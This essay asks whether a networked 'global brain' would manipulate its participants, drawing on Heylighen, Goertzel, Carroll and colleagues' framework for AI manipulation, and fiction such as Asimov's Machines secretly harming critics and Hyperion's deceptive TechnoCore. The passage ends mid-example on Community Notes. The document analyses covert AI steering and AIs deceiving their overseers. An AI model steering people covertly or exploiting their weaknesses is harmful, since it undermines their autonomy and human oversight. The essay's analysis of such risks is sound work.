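# Would a global brain of networked humans and machines manipulate the people in it?

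## What a global brain is and what would count as manipulation

A global brain is an intelligent network formed by people, their computers and the communication links between them. The name comes from a comparison with the nervous system, in which people and machines act like nerve cells and problem-solving is spread across the network as thought is spread across a brain. Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who works in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in complex systems), defined the term in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* in 2000. In his definition, the network includes everyone on the planet. It organises itself, learns, makes decisions and comes up with new ideas, and no person, organisation or computer controls it.

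In a 2011 interview with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel for H+ Magazine, Heylighen emphasized solving problems. He said that whenever a person or group needs to do something and does not know how, the global brain will suggest a range of more or less adequate approaches. With more data and better algorithms, the suggestions will improve until no individual mind can match them. On this description, a global brain is above all an adviser that its participants (the human beings who are part of it) would consult all day. Heylighen observed that people already often stop at the first result of a search engine. An adviser that people follow so readily is in a good position to manipulate them.

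Heylighen uses "global brain" in two senses. In the narrow sense, it is only the intelligent web, the algorithms that find, rank and recommend. He holds that it cannot compel anybody, since it only gives advice that people are free to ignore. In the wide sense, it is the whole global community interacting through the web. That community can adopt standards and laws, for instance on carbon dioxide, and people will have to obey them as they obey the laws of their country.

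One of Heylighen's designs illustrates the narrow sense. He and Johan Bollen designed a web that learns from its readers. If the same reader opens two pages within a short interval, the software strengthens the link between them, or creates one if there was none. Each page displays only the links whose weight exceeds a minimum, so paths that many readers follow become easy to find and neglected ones may no longer appear. The rule copies Hebb's principle from neuroscience, which says that a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when they fire in close succession. Every reader therefore unintentionally changes what later readers see.

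The idea is much older than the web, and Heylighen traces its history in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*. The philosopher Herbert Spencer based his *Principles of Sociology* (1876–1896) on the postulate that society is an organism, but he argued that it has no brain, because consciousness is spread among all its members instead of being concentrated in one part, as it is in an animal. In 1938 H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent world encyclopaedia open to everyone. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin imagined a "noosphere", a planetary network of thought and communication in which minds would unite. In 1977 the computer scientist Valentin Turchin described the metasystem transition, in which separate wholes become parts of a larger whole with its own level of control, as single cells did in the first animals. He expected human beings to do the same through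 direct links between their nervous systems. The British physicist Peter Russell coined the term "global brain" in 1982. Heylighen and Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group in 1996, which held its first workshop in Brussels from 3 to 5 July 2001.

One aim of the workshop was to agree on a definition. In their announcement, Principia Cybernetica Web's *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain* (2001), the organisers asked for papers on systems that combine human and technological components, show brain-like abilities and could matter for the whole world. These abilities had to arise from many components rather than one or a few. By that condition, a single company's AI assistant is not a global brain, however many people use it, though it can be an important part of one. The participants seem to have reached only partial agreement. Goertzel recalled in the interview that they split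 over whether a global brain already existed in 2001 or would only appear after some great change, and over whether it would grow by itself or somebody would have to engineer it. Heylighen took a middle position on both questions.

### Outside the web mind and inside it

Goertzel called his version of the global brain the global web mind. In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, written in about 1996, he expected it to come in two phases. In Phase One, the web mind is an intelligent being in its own right, and people deal with it from outside, through computer terminals or devices such as virtual-reality headsets. In Phase Two, most or all people become part of it, forming a collective entity that is partly human and partly digital.

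Goertzel saw two ways into Phase Two. One is physical and, by his own account, speculative: people might copy their minds into computers or connect their brains and senses to the network. The other needs no new hardware. As more work and leisure move onto the internet, people's patterns of behaviour become part of what the web mind can remember and use, and he thought this had already begun in some parts of the population. A web mind, he wrote, could strongly influence behaviour merely by influencing the computer environments in which people spend most of their time. It could do this by changing what appears on the screen and in which order, without implants, messages or commands.

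Phase One fits the ordinary idea of manipulation well, because there are two parties and one acts on the other. Phase Two is harder to classify, because if people are parts of the web mind, its influence on them could be described as self-control, like that of a person who keeps no sweets in the house. But people can be manipulated by something they are part of, as long as they keep their own beliefs and judgement. Officers can deceive a soldier for this reason, even though he is part of the army.

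### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Steering is a neutral word for any influence the network has on what participants do or think. Some steering is plainly acceptable, such as rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons and lets her weigh them. Coercion, such as a threat or a heavy fine, takes away her acceptable alternatives. Manipulation leaves her alternatives in place but interferes with how she chooses among them.

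Heylighen's assurance about the intelligent web addresses only coercion. Manipulation typically works on people who could have said no, so being free to ignore advice does not rule out manipulation. Definitions of manipulation differ on the roles of secrecy, intention and harm.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on the European Union's AI law, describes the view that manipulation is hidden influence as the most influential in the field. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence another person's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weak points in how that person makes decisions. Such manipulation can cost people money, but Susser and his colleagues think the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's capacity to make her own decisions. In a companion article,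 *Online Manipulation* (2019), they cite reports by investigative journalists that Facebook allowed advertisers to target vulnerable teenagers at moments when they felt worthless. This influence is hidden because a teenager who sees the advertisement does not see why it reached her at that moment.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in language models, applies the definition to AI systems as manipulators and adds that the system's objective in steering the user must also be hidden from them. This addition is useful for a network of advisers, because people can usually see a recommendation but not the purpose behind it.

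Secrecy is an imperfect test of manipulation. If a shop puts a countdown clock beside its prices, a buyer may know the clock is there to rush her and still buy in a hurry. Nothing is hidden, yet many people would call this manipulation. The philosopher Robert Noggle lists pressure as one of three common ways of characterising manipulation, alongside trickery and the bypassing of reason. The test can also count too much as manipulation. Few people understand how a recommender system (software that chooses and orders the items a person sees) makes its choices, so nearly all its influence is covert to some degree, including the useful part. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* seems about right in accepting covertness as a good proxy for manipulation while warning that relying on it sometimes backfires.

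The philosopher Marcia Baron gives a different account, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) report in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. She holds that a manipulator need not know that he intends to manipulate. It is enough that he intends to reach some aim and is reckless about how he gets there. For example, a car salesman may want a signature and not care whether he gets it through the merits of the car or the customer's embarrassment, though he may never have planned to embarrass anyone.

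We call a person reckless when he could have taken care and didn't. Software that a company has trained to increase a single quantity, its objective, seems reckless too. If the objective is the number of clicks, a click from a tired reader counts as much as one from a well-informed reader. But if the software can't tell reasons from weaknesses, it is perhaps not reckless in the sense that a person is, and the people who chose the objective would be the reckless ones.

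Carroll and colleagues examine manipulation by AI systems whose designers did not ask for it. They do not offer a finished definition, but they identify incentive, intent, covertness and harm as the dimensions along which definitions vary.

An incentive exists when influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training. They make this precise with a diagram of causes and effects. At time $x$ a system chooses posts $a_x$ for a user whose state is $s_x$ (her moods, beliefs and tastes), and then it receives a reward $r_x$. If the system maximises the sum of rewards over time, and its choice now affects her state later, there is a path

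$$a_x \rightarrow s_{x+k} \rightarrow r_{x+k}$$

which runs from the action to a later reward through the person. Such a path is what they mean by an incentive to influence her. It isn't sufficient for manipulation, since the system may never learn to exploit the path. It isn't strictly necessary either: a system with random settings could, with extremely low probability, behave like a master manipulator by accident.

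Intent is supposed to separate such accidents from a systematic pattern. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not relieve its designers of responsibility. They also discuss more exact proposals, including one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who count an action as intended if the agent performed it, had an alternative, and could expect no better result from any alternative, judged by the agent's own world model and utility function. This definition is hard to apply to many AI systems, including language models, because they have no world model or utility function that an outsider can directly inspect.

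Covertness, for Carroll and colleagues, is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Harm is the most awkward of their dimensions. One proposal they review counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off overall without it. This requires estimating how she would have developed without the system, which is difficult because people constantly change for ordinary reasons, such as reading the news. Some manipulation may even do good. Making donation the default on an organ-donor form greatly increases registrations, through inertia and the effort of opting out, and many people approve of the result. One can still object that the form bypassed people's deliberation.

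As a working definition, manipulation is steering that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons. The definition leaves most of these disputes open. It treats secrecy as strong evidence of manipulation but not a requirement for it, and harm as a separate question. Whether manipulation must be intended is still unsettled, and that is the difficult question for a global brain.

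### Whether a network can be a manipulator

Carroll and colleagues quote Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who say that manipulators influence people "intentionally and covertly". If that is right, manipulation requires somebody or something that intends it, and it is not obvious that a network without a controller can intend anything.

A group can sometimes be a manipulator. People routinely treat a company as an agent. It signs contracts, pursues plans that no single employee drew up, and keeps to them while its staff changes. Group agency requires procedures (a board, votes, accounts, reporting lines) for setting the group's aims, assessing its situation and acting on both. A crowd leaving a stadium affects traffic but has no such procedures, so it is not a group agent. A company that has decided to sell by deception is a manipulator in the full sense, even if each employee handles only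 a harmless-looking piece of the work.

A global brain in the wide sense contains thousands of such group agents, but it is probably not one itself, because humanity as a whole has no procedure for settling on an aim and then acting on it. Heylighen also denies that the network is an autonomous entity with goals apart from those of its members. A distributed system can have intentions, since people have them and a human brain is distributed over its nerve cells, but an aim has to hold the system's parts together.

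We can look for intent in a network without settling what minds are. Carroll and colleagues discuss work by Kenton and colleagues, which describes agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose a network gets people to stay online longer by sending alarming headlines, and people then stop reacting to alarm. If the network switches to flattery and the hours online recover, we have reason to think its behaviour was directed at increasing those hours. If it keeps sending alarming headlines to no effect, the longer hours were a by-product. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring intent this way, because adaptation that maintains or increases influence over a person points to something like planning.

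The test is easier to apply to one recommender system than to a planet-wide network. An investigator has to say where the system ends and the person begins. Carroll and colleagues admit that the boundaries between a person's beliefs, her preferences and the AI system are hard to draw even in the simple case, and they would be harder to draw in Goertzel's Phase Two. When millions of people and programs adapt to each other at once, some of that adaptation will look purposeful even though it serves no single purpose.

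### A driver asks for a route

Heylighen gave travel as an everyday example of what the network is for. Someone who has to get from A to B at a certain time wants to know which transport to take here and now, not the full bus schedule, so the network helps by leaving out the information they don't need.

A driver asks her phone for the way home. The northern road would take twenty minutes and the southern road twenty-four, but the phone shows only the southern road, in green and marked "recommended". She follows it, as she always does. If the screen had told her that the southern road was four minutes slower and that taking it would ease a jam for other people, the network would have been persuading her. If the police had closed the northern road, that would have been coercion. Showing her only the southern road was neither, and whether it was manipulation depends on where the aim behind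 the recommendation came from.

*The network has its own aim.* The system as a whole has come to aim at spreading traffic evenly, although no engineer gave it that goal, and it has learned that drivers follow a green line without question. If they began to distrust green lines, it would find another way to send them south. If such a system can have intentions, this is manipulation on almost any account, because the influence is hidden and exploits a habit. The harm is debatable, since she loses four minutes but may gain more on other days, when other drivers make room for her. In this case, the question is whether a global brain would acquire its own aims and manipulate people to achieve them.

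*An owner uses the network.* A restaurant on the southern road pays the company behind the app to send hungry commuters past its door at six in the evening. The manipulators here are people with ordinary motives, and the network is their tool. Heylighen worried that Google or Amazon might rank items higher because the items' owners had paid, and he called this "self-serving manipulation" that secret algorithms make hard to detect. It is fairly easy to say that this is manipulation and who is responsible for it. The remaining questions are who controls the parts of the network that everybody depends on, and what they stand to gain.

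*No engineer, advertiser or driver intends the effect.* She loses four minutes because the software gives more weight to routes that earlier drivers accepted and completed. The southern road has fewer junctions, so fewer drivers abandoned it halfway and the software recommended it more often. The software now rarely shows the northern road. This is Heylighen and Bollen's learning web applied to roads. Heylighen compares the global brain to a market, which on the whole gives people what they want but also produces booms, busts and pollution that nobody intended.

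On a strict reading of the hidden-influence account, this last case is not manipulation, because nobody intended anything. On Baron's account, the engineers may be culprits if they wanted drivers to accept suggestions and never asked why drivers accept them. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present if the software's choices shape drivers' habits and those habits raise its later score, but intent would have to be tested. Under the working definition, the answer depends on why drivers accept the southern road. If they prefer a drive with fewer junctions, the network has given decent advice and explained it badly. If they take whatever comes first on a screen, the network has exploited a weakness in their judgement, and the driver still loses four minutes even if there is no culprit. Finding out which is true requires studying how drivers respond when the display changes, since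 reading the source code will not show why they accept a route.

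## How science fiction has imagined the manipulation

Novelists have written about joined minds for well over a century. H. G. Wells, who later proposed the world brain, described an alien hive society in *The First Men in the Moon* (1901), and Olaf Stapledon used the phrase "group mind" in *Last and First Men* (1930). In many of these stories, the hive's members have no will of their own, and outsiders fear that it will absorb them too.

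The Borg of *Star Trek*, who first appeared on television in 1989, are the obvious fictional counterpart to a global brain, though Heylighen rejects the comparison. They are living beings with machine implants, linked into one collective. They take new members by force, so they do not manipulate anyone and have no need to. A victim's opinion does not affect what happens to him, and once he has joined he has no separate judgement left to exploit.

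A network has a reason to manipulate people only if it needs something from them and either cannot force them or prefers not to. Five works of fiction explore that situation in different ways. We can treat each as a thought experiment and ask who sets the network's goals, how it steers people, whether they know it, and whether they could refuse.

### Machines that everybody relies on

Isaac Asimov published "The Evitable Conflict" in *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950. The story takes place in 2052, when four supercomputers called Machines manage the world economy, each responsible for one region. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, learns that the Machines have started to make errors. He consults the officials in charge of the four regions and finds that the errors have hurt several prominent people and companies with ties to the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes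 the Machines. Byerley suspects that the Society's members are trying to undermine the Machines by disobeying their instructions, and he wants to suppress the movement.

Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have concluded that humanity's peace and prosperity depend on them, so they do a little harm to the people who threaten them. The Machines keep this secret because people would be angry and resist if they knew.

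In Asimov's stories, human engineers set the original goal, the First Law, which forbids robots to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. The Machines have extended this law from individuals to humanity as a whole. Nobody approved the extension, which permits harm to a few people even though the original law protected each person.

The steering depends on people trusting the Machines' instructions, which they do because the Machines are usually right and nobody can redo the calculations. The clearest victims of manipulation are the officials and the public, who mistake a purposeful act for an error and so keep following advice they might otherwise question. The Machines damage the businesses and careers of the Society's members but do not try to change their minds.

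Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost any say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because economic and environmental forces always settled the matter. Her reply has some weight if we care only about results, since the Machines bring peace and plenty, but it is a weak defence of their secrecy. A drought has no purpose to hide, and farmers who learn how droughts work can dig wells without the drought changing in response. If people learned how the Machines worked and acted on that knowledge, the Machines would change their plans. Asimov also guarantees that the Machines judge humanity's needs correctly. A real system could misjudge those needs while still aiming to meet them, and if it had already pushed its critics aside, few people would be in a position to correct it.

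Dan Simmons's four *Hyperion* novels (1989–1997) give the machines worse motives. A human government, the Hegemony, covers more than 200 planets, and people step instantly from one to another through portals called farcasters. The TechnoCore, a civilisation of artificial minds, created and runs the portals, and supplies the government with an adviser. Nobody knows where the Core is until *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990) reveals that it lives inside the portal network, where it secretly uses human brains as processors. Simmons refers explicitly to Teilhard de Chardin in that novel, and one can read the Core as a hostile version of his noosphere, in which the human minds don't know they are part of it.

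Using a traveller's brain in this way is a kind of theft, but it isn't yet manipulation, because he still goes where he meant to go. The Core manipulates people by hiding the theft, which keeps them using the portals, and later by fraud. It attacks the Hegemony's worlds with ships that seem to belong to the Ousters, a rival branch of humanity. The government then prepares to use a weapon, designed by the Core, that would kill every human on a planet's surface. As is usual with trickery, the government's decisions would make some sense if its beliefs were true.

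People in the novels can refuse, but the consequences are terrible. When Meina Gladstone, the head of the government, learns the truth, she orders the portals destroyed. This ends the Core's hold but also breaks up the Hegemony, with chaos and riots on many worlds. In the later novels the Core secretly works with the Catholic Church, which by then rules much of human space and can bring the dead back to life. In both arrangements the Core controls something people would find very hard to give up, so it needs less cunning than one might expect.

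The idea of using people's brains as processors has a harmless counterpart in Heylighen and Bollen's learning web, whose readers also do some of the network's processing without meaning to. The Core is sinister because of its purpose and how far it goes to hide that purpose.

### Offers, tasks and arranged events

Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006) and its sequel *Freedom™* (2010) describe a network that pays people. Matthew Sobol, a game designer dying of brain cancer, leaves behind the Daemon, a program spread over many computers that starts when his obituary appears. It first kills two programmers who helped build it without knowing its purpose. It then secretly takes over hundreds of companies and uses their money to recruit human agents. Because the Daemon pursues Sobol's goals, this resembles the case of an owner who uses the network as a tool, but Sobol is dead, so nobody can bribe,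 arrest or argue with him.

The Daemon recruits people mostly by offering them things. It gets Charles Mosely, a convicted killer, out of prison and grants his only request, to find and protect his missing son, by sending the boy to live with a safe family. It recruits Anji Anderson, a reporter who has just lost her job, to pursue stories that help its propaganda. Brian Gragg, an identity thief and keen gamer, joins by beating a hidden level in one of Sobol's games. Recruits carry out tasks, rise through numbered ranks and gain access to new technology. Some real systems also assign tasks to people.

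These offers are not obviously manipulative. An offer gives a person a reason, and Mosely knows whom he is working for and what he gets in return. But the Daemon looks for what each recruit most wants and makes its offer when he is least able to refuse, much as the advertisers in Susser and colleagues' example did with teenagers. A recruit who can judge his own task may also know very little about the plan it serves.

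The Daemon also uses coercion. Some companies surrender because they fear being destroyed, and the detective Peter Sebeck becomes an agent against his will after the Daemon frames him for its own crimes and fakes his death. Other people refuse, including Natalie Philips, a government cryptographer who turns down an invitation to join. Most of the public never faces the choice, because United States officials keep them ignorant by insisting that the Daemon is a hoax.

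*Freedom™* gives the participants some power over one another. When Gragg, by then the most powerful participant, attacks a ranch and kills civilians, the others give him so many bad ratings that he falls from level 56 to level 10. Sebeck eventually decides that the Daemon is no threat. Readers may find that hard to accept because the program began with murder, but Suarez makes it easier by having the Daemon's enemies send private armies against farming towns.

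In Charles Stross's *Rule 34* (2011), a police inspector in Edinburgh investigates the gruesome and inventive murders of spammers and learns of similar cases elsewhere in Europe. *Nudge Science Fiction II*, a review on the academic blog Crooked Timber, describes the culprit as an out-of-control spam filter that is not self-aware in the usual sense. The filter models the pathologies of individual people, partly to work out which spammers and confidence tricksters to eliminate, and it arranges events around people instead of giving them orders.

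The filter's makers gave it an ordinary goal, to reduce spam. They didn't ask it to kill anyone, but killing spammers served that goal. Carroll and colleagues study this kind of manipulation, which nobody designed. Stross's filter goes much further than the software that sent drivers down the southern road, because it picks out particular people and plans around them. It does this without anything like a self, which counters the assumption, perhaps encouraged by the other stories, that a manipulating machine must want power or have feelings about human beings.

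When manipulation works through coincidences, a person has little chance to refuse it, because nobody has made her an offer or given her advice that she could turn down. Goertzel expected something similar of his web mind.

Crooked Timber also notes Stross's interest in the idea that conscious decisions often justify what less conscious parts of the brain have already decided. If that is right, someone the filter had steered could sincerely give her own reasons for what she did, and questioning her would not reveal the steering. The idea is a problem for any definition of manipulation as bypassing judgement, since judgement may play a smaller part in ordinary decisions than people suppose. But people can still check a decision afterwards, compare notes with others and change their minds, so a manipulator has to get round that ability too.

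### A joined mind that says what it wants

*Pluribus*, a television series by Vince Gilligan, began on Apple TV in November 2025. Astronomers pick up a radio signal from space that encodes a sequence of RNA, the molecule that carries the genes of some viruses. Scientists reproduce it, and the resulting virus escapes and joins almost all of humanity into one peaceful, contented mind, known as the Others. More than 886 million people die in the process. Thirteen people are immune, including Carol Sturka, a novelist in Albuquerque.

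The joined mind in *Pluribus* consists of human brains linked by a virus. It contains no machines, so it isn't a global brain, and the series offers no evidence about what computers would do. The series is relevant because it isolates the question of how a joined mind might treat the few people who are still outside it and whom it wants to bring in.

The virus seems to set the Others' goal. Nobody chose to join on the first day, but everyone who joined now wants to bring in the rest, and they plan to build a giant antenna to send the signal on to other planets. They are open about all this and, as far as Carol can work out, cannot lie. They carefully avoid violence towards her and give her whatever she asks for, including a restocked supermarket and a live hand grenade.

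The Others also give Carol company and take it away. They send a woman named Zosia to look after her. After Carol drugs Zosia to find out whether the joining can be undone, everyone else in Albuquerque leaves. More than a month later, alone and depressed, Carol paints a message on the street asking them to come back. Zosia returns and treats her with great affection, and the Others rebuild a diner that mattered in Carol's writing career. Carol tells Zosia she knows they are trying to distract her. The two become lovers anyway, and for a while Carol stops looking for a cure and goes back to her novels.

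This is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, because Carol knows what the Others want and roughly how they are trying to get it, and their influence still works. Her loneliness gives her a reason to want company, but not to give up her separate mind, so the affection probably counts as manipulation under the working definition. It is less clear whether the departure does. Carol's outbursts of anger had already caused seizures that killed many of the Others, so they had good reason to keep away from her. We would have more reason to call the departure a tactic if solitude had failed to soften her and they had then tried another approach.

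The Others need a person's consent before they may extract the stem cells required to convert her. Kusimayu, a young villager in Peru, joins willingly. Carol refuses, but Zosia later admits that the Others are getting the cells from eggs Carol froze years earlier. This keeps to the rule about extraction while ignoring her explicit refusal.

The five works compare as follows, with the Borg as a contrast.

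| Work | Who sets the goals | How the network steers people | Do they know? | Could they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Engineers at first, then the Machines | Deliberate errors in running the economy | No | Hardly, since the Machines harm those who oppose them |
| *Hyperion* novels | The machine minds of the Core | Control of travel, advice, a faked invasion | Only late on | Yes, by wrecking their own civilisation |
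| *Daemon* and *Freedom™* | A dead programmer | Offers, ranks, tasks and threats | Recruits do, most of the public does not | Some do, others get no choice |
| *Rule 34* | The makers of a spam filter, who did not foresee the result | Models of personal weaknesses, arranged events | No | No, because nobody asks them |
| *Pluribus* (no machines) | A virus from space | Kindness, company and its withdrawal | Yes | Yes, until the Others find a way round |
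| The Borg | The collective | Force | Yes | No |

People in these works can be manipulated even when they know who is steering them, as Carol and the Daemon's recruits do. The column on goals matters more for a global brain. The goals in these works never come from the participants as a whole, the way market prices come from everyone who buys and sells. The fiction is mostly about a single agent that has taken control of a network, whereas Heylighen's global brain has no controller.

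### What a story can be evidence for

In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and errors in reasoning, criticised the use of films and novels as evidence. He reports that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard was a mention of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thinks people treat these stories as historical cases, as if the events had happened on another planet, and wonder whether history will repeat itself here, though he does not accuse them of believing the stories.

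Yudkowsky had himself made the mistake of treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had the most advanced hardware but did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was using a fictional character's injuries to argue about a real technology.

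In one of his examples, viewers see a few Borg, form a category, and then expect anyone with a brain-computer link to be cold and merciless, without asking how they know that linking minds makes people less kind. Fiction can shape expectations about manipulation in the same way. Without having observed a single case, someone who has read Simmons may assume that a network that uses people must be their enemy, while someone who has watched *Pluribus* may expect it to be gentle and patient.

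A story also has to commit itself to details. As Yudkowsky points out with a parody, a novelist cannot arm her hero with a sword at 30 per cent probability and a crowbar at 20 per cent. She has to choose, and every choice makes the whole story less likely to come true. Suppose a plot depends on ten independent details, each as likely as not. The probability that all ten hold is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

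or about one in a thousand. A statement as improbable as this carries ten bits of information, and each bit of evidence in its favour doubles the odds. Yudkowsky treats the idea that AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, as a claim of 100 bits. With 98 bits of evidence its odds would rise from $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-2}$, or one to four, and it would deserve serious attention. Five more bits would bring the odds to eight to one. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show where the effort goes. Nearly all the evidence is needed to pick this possibility out from the countless others, and a person who begins with the film has skipped that step.

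By the same arithmetic, fiction is safer to use with most of the details removed. The claim that a system can harm its critics through advice nobody can check is more likely to be true than the claim that four Machines will ruin the opponents of automation in 2052, because it is much less specific. We can also look for this kind of harm in real systems.

Even the stripped-down claim needs independent support, because an author can make any scheme succeed. The mechanisms differ in how much would have to be invented. The *Hyperion* novels need instantaneous travel, and *Pluribus* needs a virus that merges minds. Asimov's mechanism needs far less, mainly people who follow instructions they cannot verify. The Daemon's basic methods, paying people and giving them tasks, need no invention. *Rule 34* lies in between, since software that profiles people is common but arranging a murder by remote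 control is much harder. This is a reason to examine the mechanisms that need the least invention first, but it is not evidence of how often any of them would occur.

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem praised the central theme of "The Evitable Conflict" as valuable for the study of the future. In December 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance, Stross gave up the planned sequel to *Rule 34*. He remarked that almost everything in *Halting State*, the novel before *Rule 34*, had already happened, apart from Scottish independence and quantum computers that break codes. But in a comment that Willison, a software developer, posted on his weblog in November 2023, Stross insisted that science-fiction authors are entertainers and not futurists. Readers remember the novels that came true, but to know how well novelists forecast, we would also have to count the ones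 that didn't. Stross was complaining about rich men who try to build what they have read about. A novel can therefore occasionally help to bring about what it describes, which makes it an even worse guide to what would have happened anyway.

Science fiction tends to depict manipulation in ways that suit a plot. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anybody last saw a film in which humankind goes extinct without warning. Such an extinction may be more probable than a war that human heroes win against robots, but it would be less entertaining to watch. For similar reasons, a story about manipulation works best with a single hidden mind that has a plan. Asimov used four Machines, but the 2004 film *I, Robot* gives their part to one computer. Stories also need a scene in which somebody finds out. Calvin explains the Machines to Byerley, one of the Core's own minds reveals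 some of its motives to a private detective, and Zosia confesses to Carol. It also helps if the network has a weak point, so that Gladstone can defeat the Core by destroying the portals it lives in.

A real network could steer people through many small effects that nobody planned, with no one who understands the whole process and no single place to shut it off. Novelists have little use for a case like that, so its absence from fiction does not show that it is rare.

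## Whose goals the network would pursue

Heylighen expects a global brain to pursue the goals of humanity as a whole. In Principia Cybernetica Web's FAQ, he compares it to a market. Manufacturers decide how many shoes to make based on what consumers buy, without consumers ever meeting to agree on a number, and in that sense demand controls supply. The network's goals would likewise emerge from the knowledge, actions and preferences of everyone in it. It would also serve minority tastes, finding more early jazz for one person and more baroque music for another. If people decided to stop using the network, it would cease to exist.

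If he is right, the network has no goals of its own, which removes the most obvious motive for manipulation. It could still push people towards their own goals by bad means, as a personal trainer might shame a client into exercising.

A learning web gives more influence to people who use it more, much as a market gives more influence to people who spend more money. Someone who opens a hundred pages a day changes the links far more than someone who opens two, regardless of what either of them thinks the web should be for.

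Heylighen's own example reveals a deeper problem. He writes that if the public wants less pollution, the network will lead people to cleaner products. Markets often fail to do this. Suppose a town has 10,000 households, and a coal stove saves its owner \$100 a year while its smoke costs every household, including the owner's, five cents. Each household gains \$99.95 by buying one. If they all buy one, each saves \$100 and suffers

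$$10{,}000 \times \$0.05 = \$500$$

worth of smoke, so everyone is \$400 worse off. Every purchase reflected what the buyer preferred to do, and the result is one that no buyer wanted. A network that learned from these purchases would recommend coal stoves.

Governments control such side effects with regulations, taxes and subsidies. Heylighen thinks a global brain may occasionally need similar correction, probably by a supranational body that represents all users. His model is the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. This correction is sensible, but it means the network would also pursue goals that people set together, through some procedure for making rules, and not only those they express through individual purchases. Where the two conflict, as they do over coal stoves, the shared rules would have to take precedence.

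The comparison also assumes that people's wants exist before the network serves them. If the network can change what people want, satisfying those wants is weak evidence that it follows anybody's wishes.

### Sane or insane

A network that served everyone's goals faithfully would serve their bad ones too. Peter Russell, who coined the term "global brain", raised this problem in an email discussion among the early researchers, titled "Superorganism: Sane or Insane", which Goertzel quotes at length. Russell compared modern society to a cancer, whose cells work at the expense of the body and finally kill it, and he feared that the global brain had turned malignant before it was fully born. On the website for his book *The Global Brain*, he says that a network whose members mostly care about money and personal advancement is unlikely to do what is best for the human race, and "could well become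 insane".

The others disagreed about how bad people are and how much that matters. Gregory Stock, a biologist, thought selfishness was natural and modern society was wonderful despite its problems. Valentin Turchin shared Russell's low opinion of human nature. In his optimistic scenario, a calamity would be terrible enough to force people to change but would leave some of them alive, and he wanted a new philosophy to be ready by then.

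Gottfried Mayer-Kress, a physicist, thought that a system need not be selfish just because its parts are. Cells and nations look after themselves, but if communication between them is strong enough, they can settle into a common pattern in which each does better by supporting the larger system, as citizens do when they pay taxes. He noted that most nations still found it cheaper to pollute. He expected that in a global brain, Brazil would find that its own economy did better if it left the rainforest standing.

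Mayer-Kress's answer to the coal stoves is therefore to change each household's incentives, but this requires the network to detect and suppress violations of global rules. Somebody has to write those rules and decide what counts as a violation, and good communication alone will not settle whose interests the rules favour.

Goertzel asked what it would mean for a global brain to be insane. In his view, people count as insane when they see themselves and the world too differently from how others do, and often the parts of their personality also conflict. A global brain has no outside society to fit into, so he judged its sanity by how well its components understand each other. He called this an engineering problem and hoped that people could repair faults as they appeared.

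His test is little use for detecting manipulation. A con man and his victim may get on well until the money is gone, and a network could run smoothly because the people in it had stopped objecting to anything. Russell's worry is more relevant, and it does not depend on the comparison to cancer or on a collective mind. Plenty of people want to manipulate others, including some sellers, campaigners and suitors, and a network that helps everybody reach their goals will help them do it. In a market, for example, advertisers willingly buy manipulative advertising.

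People's goals also conflict. In his history of the idea, Heylighen reports that Marxists reject the comparison of society to an organism because it emphasises cooperation, whereas they study how the oppressed can be liberated. Supporters of laissez-faire economics dislike it because it treats individuals as cells that serve a collective. He replies that a more organic society would give individuals more freedom and variety. Even if it did, a network meant to serve everyone would need a way to decide what to do when its members want opposite things.

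### Agreement between opponents

Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, is one way of deciding whose goals a network pursues. Users write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context. Other users rate the notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and software uses the ratings to choose which notes to publish. The system started in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. At first a note was published if at least 84 per cent of its ratings were helpful, so an organised group could easily get a note published.

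Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the rule that replaced this threshold. The software predicts the rating $\hat{r}_{un}$ that rater $u$ will give to note $n$:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is raters' overall tendency to call notes helpful, $i_u$ is this rater's leniency, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The product of $f_u$ and $f_n$ raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The note's score is $i_n$, the helpfulness that leniency and viewpoint don't explain. The software has no data on anyone's politics. It looks for the values that best reproduce the ratings, so people who rate the same notes in the same way end up with similar values of $f_u$.

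Suppose $\mu$ is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient ($i_u = 0$), and the raters belong to two camps with viewpoints $+1$ and $-1$. A hundred people rate a note. Ninety belong to the first camp and all call it helpful, which counts as 1. Ten belong to the other camp and all call it unhelpful, which counts as 0. The software then has to satisfy

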